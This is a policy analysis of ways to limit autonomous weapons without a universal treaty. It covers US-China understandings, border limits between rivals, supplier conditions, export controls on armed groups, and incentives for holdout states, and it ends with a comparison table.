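Blanchard argues in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that diplomats have wrongly treated a binding treaty as the only alternative to failure. Some policymakers see modest steps, including non-binding ones, as part of a longer process. Others fear that a weak rule would prevent a stronger one. The landmine precedent is mildly encouraging, because governments signed the ban only 19 months after the CCW adopted weaker rules. The French idea of a hybrid document might also help, since it could combine a binding ban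 on attacking people with guidance on the other limits.

### The United States and China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed human control of military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, says they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

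As Bessent described it, the understanding would restrict very little. If a general ordered an invasion and 10,000 drones then chose their own targets, the two governments could still say they had kept to the agreement, because a human being was involved in a major military operation. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

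American behaviour that week also suggests a narrow reading. On the first day of the Geneva conference, four days before Bessent described the understanding, the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. China's position is more ambiguous. It accepts the two-tier approach in principle and says it will support a treaty when "conditions are mature", but Creutz notes that China is still developing autonomous weapons and in 2024 presented a robot dog carrying a machine gun.

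The United States and China could benefit from restraint even if no other country joined, because each worries about the other more than about any third country. Neither has a reason to leave their present understanding, because staying in it requires no sacrifice. A rule that required a person to decide on each attack would be much more tempting to break. The American plan for the Taiwan Strait depends on large numbers of uncrewed weapons, which Chinese jamming could cut off from their operators. Each country could suspect that the other's drones would switch to autonomous mode when jammed.

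The United States and China might find it easier to agree on preventing accidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two governments have agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed going further, with rules for autonomous systems modelled on a 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union told their navies to avoid collisions and mock attacks. Such rules would not require access to secret software, because each side could watch how the other's machines behaved. They would make accidents less likely but would not reduce the deliberate use of autonomous weapons. The channel would also work only if both sides answered it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence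 minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

### Limits between two rivals

Smaller rivals in a prisoner's dilemma could make agreements of their own, enforced by each side's threat to arm if the other does. No pair of rivals appears to have proposed this for autonomous weapons, but some have made similar agreements about other weapons.

China and India agreed in 1996 not to open fire within 2 kilometres of their disputed border. When their soldiers fought there in June 2020, they used clubs and stones. At least 20 Indians and four Chinese died, but the restriction on guns held. The restriction was simple, applied to a definite place and was easy to check because both sides could hear a gunshot.

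North and South Korea made an agreement in 2018 that came closer to a limit on autonomous weapons. They each demolished ten guard posts and banned drones within 10 kilometres of the border in the west and 15 in the east. North Korean drones flew into the South in December 2022, and the agreement collapsed in November 2023 after North Korea launched a spy satellite. But in 2018 it had allowed two hostile armies to inspect each other's border positions.

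Limiting where autonomous weapons can be deployed also helps a state with more than one rival. India could not easily give them up to satisfy Pakistan, because it also has to prepare for a war with China. But it could agree to keep them away from the Line of Control in Kashmir and still use them on its border with China. Pakistan would worry that India could move them back in a few days, so the agreement would reduce the danger from a border incident more than from a planned war.

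Some rivals are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because one side would gain from an arms race. South Korea would probably gain from a race with North Korea in autonomous weapons, so it would want something else in return for a limit, such as North Korea withdrawing the artillery that threatens Seoul. North Korea would then be giving up one of its most valuable weapons to stop a race that it might lose slowly. Coe and Vaynman's model allows this kind of exchange, but finding two concessions of equal value would be difficult.

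### Conditions on arms supplies

Governments that arm Ukraine or Taiwan could require a person to approve each attack made with the weapons they send. Suppliers have imposed similar conditions before. In 2023 Ukraine promised in writing not to fire American cluster munitions into towns and to record where it used them. No government appears to have formally proposed a group of suppliers that would set such conditions on autonomous weapons.

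Members of such a group could gain even if other exporters stayed out, because they would be less likely to share the blame for unlawful attacks or have their best software captured. But a member could win customers by dropping the condition. When the United States restricted its exports of armed drones, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bought Chinese ones.

Anthropic, an American company, has already tried to impose a condition of this kind. Creutz reports that it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In February 2026 the Pentagon ended its cooperation with the company, and the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A customer as powerful as the Pentagon can find another supplier and punish the one that refused. Ukraine has fewer alternatives, but it makes most of its own drones, so a condition on imported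 weapons would not cover those unless donors also attached it to money and components. Taiwan relies heavily on American arms, but the United States opposes binding rules.

The main objection is that these conditions would restrain Ukraine but not Russia, or Taiwan but not China. If autonomy became important on the battlefield, suppliers would be weakening the side they wanted to help. Ukraine's defence ministry already requires a person to verify targets, so the condition would barely restrict it at present. Suppliers could offer to lift the condition if Russia began using autonomous weapons widely, but that would remove it just as it began to limit what Ukraine did.

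### Supply controls against armed groups

Even states that want autonomous weapons themselves can benefit from keeping them away from armed groups. Shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles are an encouraging precedent. In November 2002 al-Qaeda fired two at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa and missed. A year later, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries that included Russia and the United States, agreed to supply such missiles only to governments or their authorised agents. The United States has since helped other countries destroy tens of thousands of surplus missiles.

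These controls didn't need every exporter to join, since each supplier that did closed off one source. But sponsors such as Iran would still gain by staying out or cheating, and export rules do little to stop copied software. Controls would therefore work best on complete weapons like the 358 missile and on the most reliable targeting software. They would have little effect on what states use.

### What could bring in a holdout?

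A state that fears invasion might give up autonomous weapons in return for a promise of protection. Suppose the weapons are worth 4 points to it and an ally's help would be worth 10. The state should accept only if it thinks the ally is more than 40% likely to keep its promise. After Ukraine's experience, many governments would put the chance below 40% if all they had was a written assurance.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why such promises are hard to believe. They study how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but much of the theory also applies to guarantees. A government can "tie its hands" by making a promise publicly, so breaking it would damage its reputation. The promise can still fail if the balance of power shifts so much that this damage seems trivial, or if a new leader has different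 aims. Troops stationed in the protected country are more convincing than a speech because an attack would probably kill some of them, but they are expensive and could draw the guarantor into a war it would rather avoid. Even a strong guarantee may not keep a state in a weapons treaty, since the five states that left the mine treaty all belonged to NATO.

The advantage of conventional arms is that the state already has them when a crisis starts. Air defences are especially useful, as Japan's example in the chain of rivals showed. But a state could take the missiles and later leave the treaty. A donor can reduce this risk by delivering them in stages, or by supplying launchers at once and interceptors year by year, though the recipient would then worry that the donor might withhold interceptors during a war. The treaty would also have to allow automatic air defences.

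A wartime exception would address a different fear, that of being bound by the treaty once a war starts. That fear gave Russia's neighbours a reason to leave the mine treaty early. If a treaty on autonomous weapons let a member suspend its obligations when another state invaded it, Finland or Poland might feel safe enough to join. But armies mostly use weapons in wars, so the exception could leave the treaty with little effect. Attackers also tend to claim self-defence. The treaty could let the UN General Assembly decide which state had been invaded. The Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine within a week, by 141 votes to 5, but Israel would not trust it to judge Israel's wars. A narrower exception, which let an invaded state use autonomous weapons against vehicles but never against people, would keep part of the rule in force.

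States could also make their obligations depend on whether their rivals join. The treaty banning nuclear tests, adopted in 1996, enters into force only when all 44 named states have ratified it. It is still not in force, because eight of them have not ratified it and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. A treaty on autonomous weapons that required ratification by Russia, the United States and Israel would probably not enter into force for a very long time.

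Latin American governments found a better arrangement for their treaty against nuclear weapons, signed in 1967. It would bind each state only when the whole region and the nuclear powers had accepted it, but a state could waive this condition and be bound at once, and most did. Brazil and Chile ratified without waiving it, and the treaty came into force for them in 1994, the year that Brazil's rival Argentina joined. Poland could ratify a treaty on autonomous weapons that would bind it only once Russia had joined, while Ireland accepted the obligations immediately. No state could veto the whole treaty, but it would not restrain Poland until Russia joined.

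A third version would bind Poland from the start but release it if Russia used autonomous weapons first. In the chain of rivals, this would remove the 1 point that a state lost by staying unarmed when its rival armed. Britain, France and the Soviet Union reserved a similar right when they joined the 1925 protocol against using gas, which reduced their commitment to a promise not to use gas first. They also kept gas ready for decades. States that made the same promise about autonomous weapons would go on developing and testing them, and after a disputed attack each side could accuse the other of using them first.

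### Taiwan

Taiwan cannot join a UN treaty, because the UN Secretary-General, who receives the ratifications, follows the General Assembly's 1971 decision to give China's seat to Beijing. It can still write a treaty's rules into its own law. When the UN refused to accept its 2009 ratification of two human rights covenants, Taiwan made them part of its domestic law and later invited foreign experts to review its compliance. It also passed a law against anti-personnel mines in 2006 and cleared them from the island of Kinmen.

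Foreign inspectors can also work in Taiwan, which accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although most governments do not recognise it as a state. A treaty made outside the UN could let Taiwan sign as an "entity", as a Pacific fisheries agreement did in 2000. China would object, and many governments would not risk a dispute with it to gain one more signatory.

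A promise by Taiwan would not bind China. Taiwan would give up little, though, by passing a law that forbade autonomous attacks on people unless China carried them out first. The United States could support the law through the conditions on its arms sales. If China joined a treaty, the text would have to cover civil wars as well as wars between states, because Beijing would describe an attack on Taiwan as an internal matter.

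### Comparing the candidates

For states short of soldiers, the best of these options is probably a ban on autonomous attacks on people, made outside the CCW and with a right to respond if a rival breaks it. It would leave them most of the weapons they need and would not require Russia's consent. An agreement between the United States and China could reduce the use of autonomous weapons far more, but only if it covered individual attacks as well as the decision to start a major operation.

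| Candidate | Do members gain without the holdouts? | Would a member gain by leaving? | Effect on the use of autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty outside the CCW | A little, more if arms producers join | Not while it feels safe; frontline states might | Small at first, larger if stigma spreads |
| Ban on autonomous attacks on people | Yes, if members would otherwise threaten each other | Yes, if infantry is its main threat | Moderate among members |
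| Limits of place and time | Yes, if the limits are precise | Little, if the limits are loose | Small unless the limits are strict |
| US–China understanding | Yes | No, as it stands; yes, if it covered each attack | Almost none now, potentially very large |
| Limits between two rivals | Yes, if both prefer restraint to an arms race | Yes, unless it expects the rival to respond | Large in one place, none elsewhere |
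| Suppliers' conditions | Some, through less blame and leakage | Yes, by selling without conditions | Moderate for clients, none for their enemies |
| Supply controls against armed groups | Yes | Only if it sponsors a group | Moderate for complete weapons, small for copied software |
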